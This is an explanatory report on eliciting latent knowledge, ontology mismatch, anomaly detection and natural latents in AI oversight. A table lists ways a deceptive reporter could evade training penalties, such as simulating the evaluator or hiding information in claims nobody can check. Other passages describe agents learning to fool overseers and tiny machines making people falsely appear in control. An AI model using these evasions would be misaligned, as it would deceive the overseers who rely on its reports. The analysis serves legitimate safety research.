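A penalty on computation time is more promising. A human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, while a direct translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has ten trillion variables, even looking up an answer may take a lot of computation. The simulator's work stays constant as the predictor grows if the inferences that humans make in the training cases are easy enough. Some inferences are extremely hard, such as reading an encrypted message, but both reporters may fail at those, in which case the penalty wouldn't favor either one. Christiano and colleagues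 still can't rule out a cleverly chosen training set on which direct translation saves enough time to be favored.

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for new ideas. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The first three penalties in this table come from Christiano's report and the other three from prize entries:

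| What training penalises | Why this might favour direct translation | How a bad reporter could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Using values that the predictor computes late | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the video | What a human will believe is sometimes settled before the truth is |
| Working with many different predictors | A translation depends on the details of one predictor | Check for the expected predictor, and answer nonsense if it is a different one |
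| Inconsistent answers across cases | A simulator's answers change when tampering becomes invisible | Work out which answers would look consistent to the people checking |
| Abrupt changes in the answer after tiny changes in the predictor's state | Similar situations should get similar descriptions | In some models a tiny change, such as adding "not", stands for a large change in the world |
| Answers that are little use to a second AI | Correct answers carry information about the predictor's state | Hide that information in claims nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon |
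| Large changes to the reporter as the predictor grows | An honest reporter should need only small updates | A new way of modelling the world may need a whole new translation |

A patient robber illustrates the first row. He rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and he will carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once he has rigged the camera, people will believe that the diamond is safe, even though the predictor has not yet computed whether he will take it. A reporter that answers "yes" at that point finishes sooner than one that waits for that computation.

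The last row is the most relevant to vocabularies of different fineness. The Alignment Research Center illustrates it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. One model of the game tracks every cell, and another tracks gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. A predictor that uses gliders could give cell-based predictions a low weight at first, then increase it smoothly. The direct translator would need a complete translation for cells as soon as they had any weight. Adding a human simulator for the cell-based part might be simpler.

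### Mismatches that are neither finer nor coarser

Christiano and colleagues don't expect the real mismatch to be a strict refinement, like the one between layers of physics. They consider that one of the milder possibilities, because a suitable regularizer would probably find the translation relatively easily. Scientists might also keep up with the machine through ordinary science, by tracking how the new structures make up the old ones.

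They also consider a machine whose concepts are coarser than ours, which might forecast the long-term future from principles about memes and sociology without referring to any individual's beliefs. But their main worry is a messy mismatch, in which the machine's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours, and people may not recognise them as abstractions at all. They point out that researchers can recognise some of the computation inside large language models, but that a lot of it remains unrecognisable. They think such models might mostly use human concepts, but say they don't know enough to be confident.

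When the mismatch is that messy, there may be no translation map to find, as with smoke in the office. Christiano and colleagues are also unsure whether ontology identification is 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty in ELK.

### Whether the predictor shares the concept

ELK assumes that the predictor in some sense knows whether the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues list several signs of such knowledge, including a feature of the predictor's computation that reliably tracks the diamond and improves its predictions. One could object that this presupposes a concept shared by the predictor and people. Without one, there might be no natural difference between a direct translator and a human simulator, and people might need all of the predictor's knowledge to tell them apart.

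The objection is right about knowledge, but refinement requires less. A complete list of atoms and their positions determines whether the diamond is in the vault, even if the predictor never groups atoms into stable objects. The reporter can do the grouping itself. But suppose a sheet of paper in the vault carries an encrypted message. The ink may determine what the message says, yet no reporter could decipher it in a reasonable time. So refinement guarantees that a correct answer exists, but not that the system can compute it.

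Two models can also track the same thing in unrelated ways. One might locate a footballer from a GPS tag and the fact that people move continuously, while another might use news about his matches and private life. Both could place him in the right city, but a regularizer that assumes continuous movement would suit only the first.

### Extending a concept from easy cases

Suppose someone found a general method for ontology identification. Given a predictor and an error-free set of easy cases, it returns a reporter that answers "yes" only when that is correct, and does so for at least one case outside the set. The user could add that case to the set and run the method again. Each round adds at least one correct answer, so if the number of cases is finite, the process ends only when it has found every case where the answer is "yes".

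That seems too optimistic. Suppose a surgical robot's plan turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy but starves because it can't live on any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond would still be everything its owner wanted. To apply "healthy" and "diamond" correctly in these cases, the method seems to need to know what people value in dogs and diamonds, and a finite set of easy answers might not contain that information.

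This argument gives us reason to suspect that the method is impossible, but doesn't prove it. A reporter could answer "unclear" about the mirrored dog, and the process could stop before covering every case. A planner that accepted only a clear "yes" would then stay among the clear cases. Anyone who thinks "healthy" has no settled meaning for a mirrored dog should also reject the premise that the method always adds another case.

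These replies seem sufficient for the vault, because people know exactly what a hidden theft is even when they can't detect one. ARC's narrow version of ELK covers only questions whose meaning is this clear. The mirrored dog is more like the Newtonian's question about mass, where the machine draws a distinction that people's use of the word has never settled.

### Translations that researchers might invent

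Christiano and colleagues think researchers would face the same difficulty if they skipped the reporter's training and read the diamond's position directly from the predictor's activations. If a human concept is a very complicated function of the activations, a reporter can "make up" the structure researchers are looking for.

Suppose one part of the predictor is a counter that takes a different value in every training case. A long table from counter values to answers would match every label, although the counter carries no information about diamonds. Limiting the table's length would exclude this translation, but it could also exclude the correct one, which may be long too. A complexity penalty can fail for the same reason. The finer the machine's concepts, the harder it may be to tell whether a translation captures what they mean or was only constructed to fit the labels.

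Researchers could limit this freedom by allowing only linear translations, in which each human feature is a weighted sum of machine features. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, study these for a related purpose. They want to infer what people value from their feedback, even when people are mistaken about what an AI did. Let λ(ξ) list how strongly each human feature is present in a course of events ξ, and let λ̂(ξ) do the same for the machine's features. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that satisfies

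Ψ λ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every ξ

Whether a coarsening is linear depends on how the machine stores its information. If it has a feature for each position that is 1 when the diamond is there and 0 otherwise, then "inside the SmartVault" is the sum of the 300 million features for positions in the room. If it stores the diamond's coordinates as three numbers, no weighted sum of those numbers is 1 throughout the room and 0 outside it.

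The main example in Lang and Forré is also a coarsening. A hand and a button each occupy one square of a two-by-two grid, which gives 16 states. The human ignores rotations and reflections, so only three states remain: the hand is on the button (4 of the finer states), beside it (8) or diagonal to it (4). The human wants the hand to press the button, but sees the grid only from below and can't always tell where the hand is.

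Lang and Forré prove that researchers sometimes don't need to find the translation, as long as it exists. Suppose the translation is linear and also converts a description of the human's beliefs after each observation, written in the machine's features, into the human's actual beliefs. Then the finer model can represent everything the human might value and the feedback that would result. If the feedback leaves no ambiguity within the finer model, researchers can infer the correct values without knowing the human's own features, though they still need to describe the human's beliefs in the machine's features.

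But a finer model can leave more ambiguity. In the grid, the human merges two states, and no observation gives them reason to think one more likely than the other. A reward of +1 for pressing in one and −1 for pressing in the other would cancel out in the human's feedback, so the feedback can't rule it out. Lang and Forré solve this by assuming that symmetrical states earn the same reward. But to assume this, a researcher has to know which fine states the human merges, which is a large part of what the translation map contains.

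### An impossibility theorem with a shared vocabulary

Training can select the wrong reporter even when there is nothing to translate. Friedl, Ward and colleagues represent training with causal influence diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). These are networks of variables in which arrows show causal influence, with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. An answer is honest if it gives the most probable value according to the agent's own model, but the evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess.

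Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. Suppose also that the training method does not distinguish between agents that act optimally across the training conditions. Friedl and colleagues prove that the resulting agent may then simulate the evaluator instead of being honest. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training that follow a pattern an agent can learn, every optimal agent simulates the evaluator.

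The proof assumes that the developers and the agent agree on the variables in the environment, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. The difficulty therefore can't come entirely from mismatched vocabularies, though a mismatch can add to it by making the honest reporter longer or slower than the simulator.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that training may produce a simulator, and it covers only methods with no preference among optimal agents. A regularizer that depends on an agent's internal computation creates such a preference, so the theorem doesn't rule out the penalties ARC considered. Friedl and colleagues also ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model. This can happen when the agent's concepts and human ones are messily mismatched, but not when the agent's concepts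 strictly refine the human ones.

### What experiments can test

Experiments have shown that feedback can reward a machine for only appearing to succeed. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball it was supposed to grasp. In a 2024 experiment, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether an agent had reached a diamond or a ghost, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. People already have words for the hidden difference in both experiments, so neither tests what happens when a machine's concepts are finer than ours.

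The same limitation can affect tests that plant a secret in a model. Friedl and colleagues call for more work with such models, to see whether elicitation methods can recover the secrets. To score the results, researchers must be able to state the secret in their own words. The test therefore involves translating finer concepts into coarser ones only if the model stores the secret in finer terms than the researchers use.

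The Game of Life would allow a more direct test, because researchers know exactly which patterns of cells are gliders. They could train a predictor on cells and train a reporter on small boards where people can count the gliders. They could then falsify the display of a larger board and check whether the reporter's count matches the board or the display.

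## What a correct translation leaves out

Suppose training produces a direct translator, a reporter that applies the correct map and answers honestly. The overseer still learns only what human terms can express. In 2021 Christiano asked whether that would be good enough. Imagine an AI that models the bacteria in Alice's lungs, while the people it reports to know only that she is "sick" and that sickness takes an unpredictable course. The correct map discards which bacteria she has and where they live, so what the bacteria do next looks random to those people.

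People who lacked even the word "sick" would be worse off, because Alice's cough would itself seem random to them. Human vocabulary is usually flexible enough for people to say at least that something odd is making Alice cough. But some states don't fit the available words well. If Alice carries a few unusual bacteria that will never make her ill, neither "sick" nor "not sick" fully describes her condition. Christiano thought the right answer would mention the complication, though he didn't think safety depended on it.

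His more worrying example is a plan that involves building tiny machines that could easily overpower people. Computers made out of these machines are steering events, but once the map has translated the situation into human terms, people seem to be in charge. An overseer who asks "Are we in control?" might therefore be told "yes".

One could object that this "yes" is a mistranslation, because people who say they are in control usually mean that nothing else could overrule them. On that reading, a correct map would produce "no". The example works only if "in control" means something shallower, such as holding office and giving orders.

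### Harm that reaches human terms

Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem, then later thought it was probably tolerable, though he wasn't confident. His main reason was that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people do understand. For example, if Alice's bacteria are going to kill her, people can understand that she will die even if they don't understand bacteria.

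He didn't think people had to evaluate everything an AI does as it happens. They need to stay safe and think carefully about what they want, while the AI keeps their options open. If that goes well, they will eventually learn about the tiny machines and can then decide whether they were ever really in control.

The machines could still interfere with how people think. But people's wishes about their own thinking are in human terms, so any interference they would object to must affect something those terms describe. For example, the machines might bias random-looking events in people's brains so that people make more paperclips. Even without knowing how the bias works, people could discover that these events consistently favour paperclips.

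Christiano considered an AI that predicts only a few weeks ahead but whose machines will do harm decades later. He argued that an AI causing such harm must be doing some abstract reasoning about the distant future, so people need honest answers drawn from that reasoning. If computers built from tiny machines do the reasoning instead, the AI must either simulate them or reason about what they will do, and a reporter could translate either one.

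The reply about distant harm seems too quick. The planner at the port chose ice plugs because they were cheap, without reasoning about what happens to ice at sea. A planner could similarly choose a cheap paint that damages people's nerves thirty years later, even if nothing in the system represents the damage. Christiano could fairly say that the system doesn't know about the damage, and that no translation can fix that. But a finer description can still help before anyone knows the consequences, because it shows people what to investigate. A chemist who heard that the paint contained an untested compound could test it, while an overseer who heard only "painted" would have no reason to.

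Christiano also added the condition that people must otherwise be able to compete with the AI. In practice, they would need help from an honest AI that is as good at reasoning about consequences as anything working against them.

### Questions people can already ask

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues have a similarly modest goal, narrow elicitation, which means getting unambiguous answers to questions that already make sense to the human. The reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts, and important events may happen that people have no way to ask about.

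People do need to know why the humans on camera look safe. The expected story is that the AI met their needs, they went on with their lives, and a working camera recorded them. But other histories would produce the same video. The camera might be pointing at a moving picture, at automata, or at actors trained to seem happy. It might even show the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Each of these scenes looks ordinary only because someone deliberately made it look that way. The reporter has to distinguish them from the expected story, but it may explain them as chance or as something beyond human understanding.

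In one of the report's examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7" because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people don't expect a better one for such a choice. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People would normally explain this by saying that Bob knows the answer and is inclined to give it. But if someone has replaced the part of his brain responsible for this with a device that computes "Paris", a reporter fails if it says he gave the answer because he learned it in school, since that is plainly false.

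In another example, a man asks whether a chair is the one he was sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, even if it represents only constantly changing fields and no lasting objects. The man explains why the chair looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05 by assuming that it has persisted. If a thief had secretly swapped it for a lookalike, it would look the same because the thief chose a good match, and it would be false to say that nothing had happened to the chair, even if the swap used physics no human knows. If the thief had replaced it piece by piece, "Is it the same chair?" might have no clear answer, but "nothing has happened to it" would still be false.

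Asking about an object's history can help when its classification is unclear. Suppose an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch. People may disagree about whether it counts as a strawberry, but they can ask whether it grew on a plant. If the AI made the plant too, they can ask where that came from, and keep going until they reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

The report also imagines overseers who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while their AI knows about viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party. If miasma is the only way people explain such clusters, the AI should say that miasma was present. The word then refers, like one of Lewis's names, to whatever usually fills that role. But if a bioterrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI shouldn't blame miasma, because the usual cause was absent. Christiano and colleagues think the boundaries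 here are fuzzy. They wouldn't count a wrong answer as a failure of ELK, because the theory of miasma is too poor to support unambiguous statements.

Even the intended answer could lead to a bad decision. People who get the answer "miasma" may air out the house but still let the sick share a room with the healthy. They would do better to ask, "If my aunt nurses my brother, is she more likely to fall ill?" A correct answer could protect her, even though the question doesn't mention viruses.

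Narrow elicitation can distinguish people who are safe for reasons nobody understands from dead people who still appear happy on camera, but it can't distinguish noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker, or the AI itself, could exploit this limitation to cause long-term changes that people would dislike.

### Deferring to a future self

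Christiano and colleagues nevertheless think narrow elicitation has a good chance of being enough for safety, because people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. Someone today can't evaluate the distant future but can ask about the next 24 hours.

Suppose the AI can lock the door tonight or leave it open. The owner asks what would happen to them in each case and learns that they would miss a meal if the door stayed open, so they prefer to delegate to the self who would exist tomorrow if the door were locked. That self chooses a successor in the same way, and so on for a long time. The AI predicts how much the last person in the chain would like each action it could take now, and acts on that prediction. People can also delegate to someone else whose judgement they trust more.

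The AI needs to keep people safe and acquire resources they can use later for whatever they decide they want. It doesn't need to predict distant people's opinions in detail. The person who evaluates a possible future must not be one of the people living in it, because the AI could otherwise make those people easy to please.

Small errors could add up along the chain. If each daily choice had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong unnoticed, the chance of at least one such error over ten years would be about 31%. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already face this risk, since what they do today affects who they will be tomorrow. But people don't ordinarily run a powerful search over their possible future selves. As with the port's seals, search can make a rare error common among options that look equally good to the person choosing.

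### The paperclip advertisement

The report's main example of such an error is a ten-second advertisement made by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing in the viewer's deliberation looks wrong, so a reporter limited to narrow elicitation would report no problem. If the AI defers to the viewer's future self, it will conclude that the advertisement had an excellent outcome.

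Christiano and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to recognise the manipulation. Before seeing an advertisement, the viewer had no strong preference about which of many they would see, so the AI can consider the future selves who would result from each. Almost all would think a world devoted to paperclips is bad, and only the one who saw the marketer's advertisement would disagree.

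To put invented numbers on this, let there be 1,000 possible advertisements. The manipulated self gives the paperclip world a score of +100, and the other 999 each give it −10. The average is

(999 × (−10) + 100) / 1000 = −9.89

The AI would choose the paperclip world if it consulted only the self who saw the advertisement, but it rejects that world based on the average score.

The method depends on manipulation being rare. If 600 of the 1,000 advertisements promoted paperclips as effectively, the average would be +56. Christiano and colleagues expect manipulation to be rare by default, because it happens only when someone selects their actions very carefully. To protect people against an outside attacker, though, the AI would also have to predict what would have happened if the attacker had acted differently. They say this may remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK.

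They also describe a case that the average gets wrong. Suppose a slight change in the atmosphere makes people lose their judgement, but too gradually for an observer to notice. If there are 1,000 possible atmospheres and people stay sane only in the ordinary one, then 999 of the 1,000 future selves have lost their judgement. In the average, the 999 outweigh the one, as happened with the advertisement.

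To handle this, Christiano and colleagues would start from the average but let certain arguments override it. One such argument is that a situation is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. An argument that a situation would have arisen by default doesn't count, because an adversary may have arranged the default. The AI wouldn't need to know why a strange atmosphere is harmful. It could protect people from some changes or introduce them slowly.

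This requires a way to measure closeness. People would notice air five degrees warmer than usual but might not notice a trace of nerve poison, so in human terms the poisoned air is closer to normal. The AI would have to compare atmospheres in its own finer vocabulary and judge which differences matter to a human brain.

Christiano and colleagues currently regard the atmosphere as a general challenge of rapid technological change rather than an alignment problem. That seems fair when nobody intends the harm. But their remedy for deliberate manipulation also requires the AI to know whether the one dissenting self is the victim or the only one still thinking clearly.

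### Late, scattered and permanent harm

Familiar words can still describe the eventual result of a delayed harm. *implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the ELK report, describes the mirrored dog's owner as someone who has never heard that molecules can be left- or right-handed. Even an autopsy would show normal organs. An honest reporter may say that the dog will be "healthy" tomorrow, but it should say that the dog will be "dead" next month.

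Christiano's principle therefore holds here if the system can predict far enough ahead and someone asks about the right date. A chain of 24-hour judgements could miss the problem until the dog was already starving. Christiano and colleagues do want the regrets of later selves to influence what the AI does now, but they say this introduces significant complications.

Harm can also be too scattered to show up in any single event. Suppose a port inspector asks Bob for a random number from 1 to 10 each day and searches that lane. A smuggler uses lane 4, and a device in Bob's brain stops him from saying "4". On any one day, "randomness" is an acceptable explanation of his answer. But the chance that an unbiased Bob would never say "4" in 100 days is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A subtler device might reduce the chance of a "4" from 10% to 9%. The shortfall would take about 8,100 days, or 22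 years, to reach three standard deviations, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

An overseer with an honest reporter doesn't have to wait that long. "How often will Bob choose lane 4 next year?" is a question in human terms, and a system that models the device can answer it now. The overseer only has to think to ask about the total.

Permanent harm is a harder case. Suppose a plan sterilises a field to stop a blight and wipes out a rare microbe that lived only there. The machine distinguishes soil with the microbe from soil without it, but people call both "soil". Fifty years later, they discover that the microbe could have provided a drug for a common disease. They fully understand the consequence, but only after it is too late to prevent it.

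An AI that tries to preserve people's options might keep a sample of the soil, which would be easy. But it can't preserve everything, because almost any event is irreversible when described finely enough. Nobody can put each molecule back after stirring milk into tea. So the AI has to guess which of its distinctions future people will care about, and deferring to those people doesn't help if it guesses wrong.

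### Values that depend on finer distinctions

The principle that harm must have understandable consequences is most convincing for things people already value and can describe. Christiano and colleagues accept that people may need new concepts to decide whether an alien form of life is morally valuable. The same could be true of tiny machines. Suppose one kind can suffer and another can't, but people call both "equipment". The suffering might never affect anyone's health or show up on camera. People do understand suffering, so in one sense the principle still holds. But whether the word applies to such a machine may be the sort of borderline question that narrow elicitation excludes. Future people might settle it, but only after some machines had already suffered.

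*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that people's values also affect how they extend ordinary factual concepts. It describes a paragliding event that distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots. A very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the required licence. The organisers easily found a way to fit this person in, but facts about the pilot alone didn't settle how. They could treat the newcomer as unlicensed if they cared mainly about the law, or like the licensed pilots if they cared mainly about safety.

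As with the mirrored dog, a system would have to know what people value to classify the pilot correctly. A commenter replied that if licences and experience always went together in training, the system could notice a case that had one without the other and decline to judge it. According to the write-up, knowing when to decline also requires knowledge of people's values, because a new case differs from the old ones in countless ways and most of them don't matter.

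This criticism is more serious for the plan of deferring to future selves than for the vault, because a long chain of delegates has to keep applying words such as "safe" and "healthy" as people and their surroundings change. Christiano and colleagues respond that if it is ever unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so the AI can avoid such cases. This precaution is sensible, but it could also rule out unfamiliar changes that people would welcome, such as a treatment that replaces damaged neurons. It also doesn't protect the suffering machines, because nothing about the humans is unclear.

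### Checking for unusual reasons

In November 2022, Christiano published a different approach to the vault that he developed with Mark Xu. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether the diamond appears safe for the normal reason. Researchers would collect cases without tampering and use the predictor's internal workings to explain why it expects the camera to show a diamond. They would then check whether that explanation applies to a new case.

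For example, the diamond may normally look the same from one video frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber replaces it with a fake between two frames, the image stays the same but the explanation no longer applies, even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. The atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them, but the robbery was a huge disturbance that happened to leave matching atoms behind.

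This approach could catch tricks that human terms can't describe, since an overseer could reject a plan because it worked in an unfamiliar way, even without knowing how it worked. But good plans can be unfamiliar too. The Alignment Research Center concedes that if nobody tried to steal the diamond in the training cases, a clever new defence might look as suspicious as tampering. When Christiano posted the proposal on the Alignment Forum as paulfchristiano (2022), a commenter, Vaniver, objected that the typical important case is wanting to do things for unusual reasons. This is a strong objection, since much of the point of a highly capable AI is to find solutions that people would not.

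Even familiar cases can cause false alarms. Suppose researchers know that tampering accounts for at most 1% of the cases in which the diamond appears safe, but they don't know which mechanism is tampering. If 100 equally common mechanisms produce that appearance, any one of them could be tampering. A cautious detector would then have to flag every case that depends on just one of them.

Using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, might keep the detector from flagging good defences. If nobody tries to steal the diamond or the AI stops the thief, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. A thief who takes the diamond has to fool each sensor separately. The detector could therefore look for the point where the explanations of the two readings meet. The Alignment Research Center had mostly set this idea aside until it had a better account of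 what counts as an explanation. Filan (2023) interviewed Xu about the approach, including the core problem of how anomalies relate to bad behaviour.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes a practical version tested on language models, in which detectors use a model's internal features to flag cases that differ substantially from those in training. The detectors distinguished these cases well on some tasks, but the researchers think both detection and evaluation need to improve before anyone relies on such detectors in high-stakes settings.

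Even a reliable detector might not catch the paperclip advertisement, because the advertisement may change someone's mind through the same processes as any other persuasive message. With a fake diamond, by contrast, the usual explanation of what the camera shows no longer holds.

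## When a human concept is sure to survive translation

This report has so far assumed that a machine's concepts refine human ones, so that every state in its model has a correct human description. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves something close to this for certain concepts. It gives conditions under which one agent's concept must be a function of another agent's concepts, even if nobody knows what those other concepts are.

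Temperature is a clear example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two chunks of gas that are far apart in a sealed container at equilibrium, meaning the position and velocity of every molecule in each chunk. Temperature is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain its observations.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable Λ mediates between two observations if they are independent for anyone who knows Λ:

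P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Fast molecules in one chunk make fast molecules in the other more likely, so each chunk gives information about the other when the temperature is unknown. Collisions have scrambled everything except the temperature, so temperature mediates between the chunks, meaning that the state of one gives no further information about the other once the temperature is known.

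A latent variable is redundant if each observation alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Temperature comes very close to meeting this condition, because even a tiny volume of air is enough to determine it precisely. A cube of air a thirtieth of a millimetre wide contains about a trillion molecules, and their velocities determine the temperature to about one part in a million.

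Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Many variables meet only one of the conditions. The complete state of the first chunk mediates, but it isn't redundant, because it can't be worked out from the second chunk. Whether the gas is above 40 °C is almost perfectly redundant, but it doesn't mediate, because two chunks of a hot gas still share an exact temperature.

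An everyday example in *Natural Latents: The Concepts* is the general properties of dogs, rather than the details of any particular dog. Concepts like this may explain how babies can learn a word from a few examples. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a baby must have almost finished picking out possible meanings before hearing the word.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

Their first theorem is that if one variable mediates between two observations and another is redundant over them, the first determines the second.

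To see why, let Λ be an unfamiliar variable in a machine's model that mediates between the two chunks. Suppose that one value of Λ left 20 °C and 30 °C equally likely. Each chunk alone reveals the temperature, so each would indicate 20 °C half the time and 30 °C half the time. Because Λ mediates, the chunks are independent once its value is fixed, so half the time they would indicate different temperatures. That contradicts redundancy, which requires both chunks to indicate the same temperature. Any other split between two temperatures leads to the same contradiction, so each value of Λ allows only one temperature.

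### What Alice can guarantee

Wentworth and Lorell then imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the world. The agents divide part of the world into the same two observations and assign them the same probabilities. Each has a latent variable that mediates between the observations. Alice can guarantee that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

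One direction follows directly from the first theorem. Bob's variable mediates, so if Alice's is redundant, his determines hers.

For the other direction, suppose Bob uses the complete state of the first chunk as his latent variable. This mediates between the chunks, because someone who knows everything about the first chunk can't learn more about it from the second. Alice's guarantee holds for this choice only if the first chunk determines her variable. Bob could also have used the second chunk, so that chunk must determine her variable too, which means her variable is redundant.

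In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader explained that Alice's own variable has to mediate because it could otherwise be a constant, such as the number 7. A constant is a function of anything Bob might use, but it carries no information about the gas.

A human overseer's term therefore survives translation if it is redundant and the machine's variables mediate, even if it isn't a natural latent. For example, "above 40 °C" survives, although it leaves out most of what the chunks have in common. A natural latent is the most informative term with this guarantee, because it determines every redundant variable. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

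### Two batches of coin flips

Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. Let ε_med be the information that the observations still share once Λ is known, and let ε_red be a limit on the conditional entropy of the redundant variable Λ′ given either observation. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In one worked example, Carol has a coin whose probability of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is heads if more than half the flips were heads. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is zero.

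The first batch determines its own median, and the second batch nearly determines it too, because the two medians are likely to differ only if the coin is close to fair. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the first median is in doubt for only about 6% of the possible biases. For those biases, the uncertainty is roughly 1 bit. The exact average is 0.058 bits, so by the formula, someone who knows the bias is uncertain about the median by at most about 0.12 bits.

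Wentworth and Lorell leave a tighter bound as an exercise. Once Carol knows the bias, she can learn nothing more about the first batch from the second, so knowing the bias must help her predict the first median at least as well as seeing the second batch would. Her uncertainty about that median is therefore at most 0.058 bits. A direct estimate gives about 0.04 bits.

The difference between a weld and an ice plug at the port came to only 0.045 bits, so a machine's variables could meet a bound of 0.058 bits and still contain no information about which seals are ice.

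The requirement that each observation determine the latent variable is also strict. A looser definition lets the variable contain some noise, provided that someone who has seen one observation learns nothing more about the variable from the other. Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever an approximate latent of this looser kind exists, a strict one does too, but withdrew it after finding a fatal flaw. *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) offers a new proof.

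### A human as Alice and an AI as Bob

Suppose Alice is a person who thinks in terms of temperature, and Bob is an AI whose variables no human would recognise. If Bob's variables account for everything the two chunks have in common, and Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the chunks, then Bob's variables determine the temperature. Temperature is therefore a coarsening of Bob's variables, and a correct translation map from them to temperature exists.

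Even if a human concept is sure to survive translation, we can't infer anything from that about the rest of what the machine represents. A temperature reading to the nearest hundredth of a degree, over a range of 100 degrees, takes about 13 bits. A description of every molecule in a litre of air takes on the order of 10²⁴ bits. Someone who knows only the temperature can't work out the positions of the molecules or tell whether a speck of grit is about to hit a valve.

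The proof also suggests a way to translate. The translator takes a value of the machine's variable, generates a state of one chunk that fits it, and reads the temperature off that chunk. It therefore infers the answer from observations, just as the human simulator in the vault infers its answer from the video. This works for temperature because either chunk determines it. The video doesn't determine whether the diamond is real, so the theorem gives no guarantee in the cases that make the vault problem hard.

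A reader in the LessWrong discussion suggested sending an AI to gather information about future observations. People could then, in principle, estimate a redundant quantity from the AI's variables without making the observations themselves. But the reader acknowledged that people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

### An AI as Alice and a human as Bob

The theorem also applies with the roles reversed. If the person's variables account for everything the two chunks have in common, then any machine concept that can be worked out from either chunk alone is a function of those variables. For example, an AI might track the average speed of the molecules in a known gas. That concept is new to someone who has only used a thermometer, but the temperature determines the average speed.

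Suppose instead that the gas is a mixture of helium and nitrogen in unknown proportions. The AI tracks the proportion of helium, which can be learned from each chunk but not from the temperature. This is consistent with the theorem because temperature no longer mediates between the chunks. Even when the temperature is known, finding a lot of helium in one chunk makes it more likely that the other has a lot too.

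If a machine has a redundant concept that a human model can't express, the human model must leave some correlation unexplained or make different predictions. People could look for that correlation in the data without knowing what the machine's concept is. This wouldn't work for a concept that concerns only one chunk, such as the path of a single molecule.

### When the AI predicts better

Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two observations. Even that agreement is doubtful if the AI knows more than the person. Suppose the AI knows that someone has switched on a heater at one end of the container. The person expects both chunks of gas to have the same temperature, while the AI expects their temperatures to differ. Under the AI's probabilities, "the temperature of the gas" is then no longer redundant.

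Newton's term "mass" failed similarly at speeds where Newtonian predictions go wrong. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could look for natural latents to check whether their concepts will carry over into later theories. The guarantee holds only where the old theory's predictions were right.

Nearly identical predictions don't guarantee that a concept will survive translation. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown this with an example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). A channel takes in a million random bits and puts out another million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input. The other is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 1 in 2^50.

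The two agents' predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the first agent has a natural latent that contains the whole message, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For the second agent, an empty variable is a natural latent with an equally small error. Translating the second agent's latent into the first's would therefore require getting a million bits from an empty variable.

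Some readers doubted that this was a defect. One argued that the two agents believe they live in very different worlds, and that people and AIs trained on similar data may not differ in this way. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep a separate set of concepts for each theory and work out which applied. These are good replies if each agent thinks the other's theory might be true. But if a person is sure that a camera feed is live and an AI knows it is a recording, they disagree in much the same way as the agents in the example, and an overseer would need the translation most in that situation.

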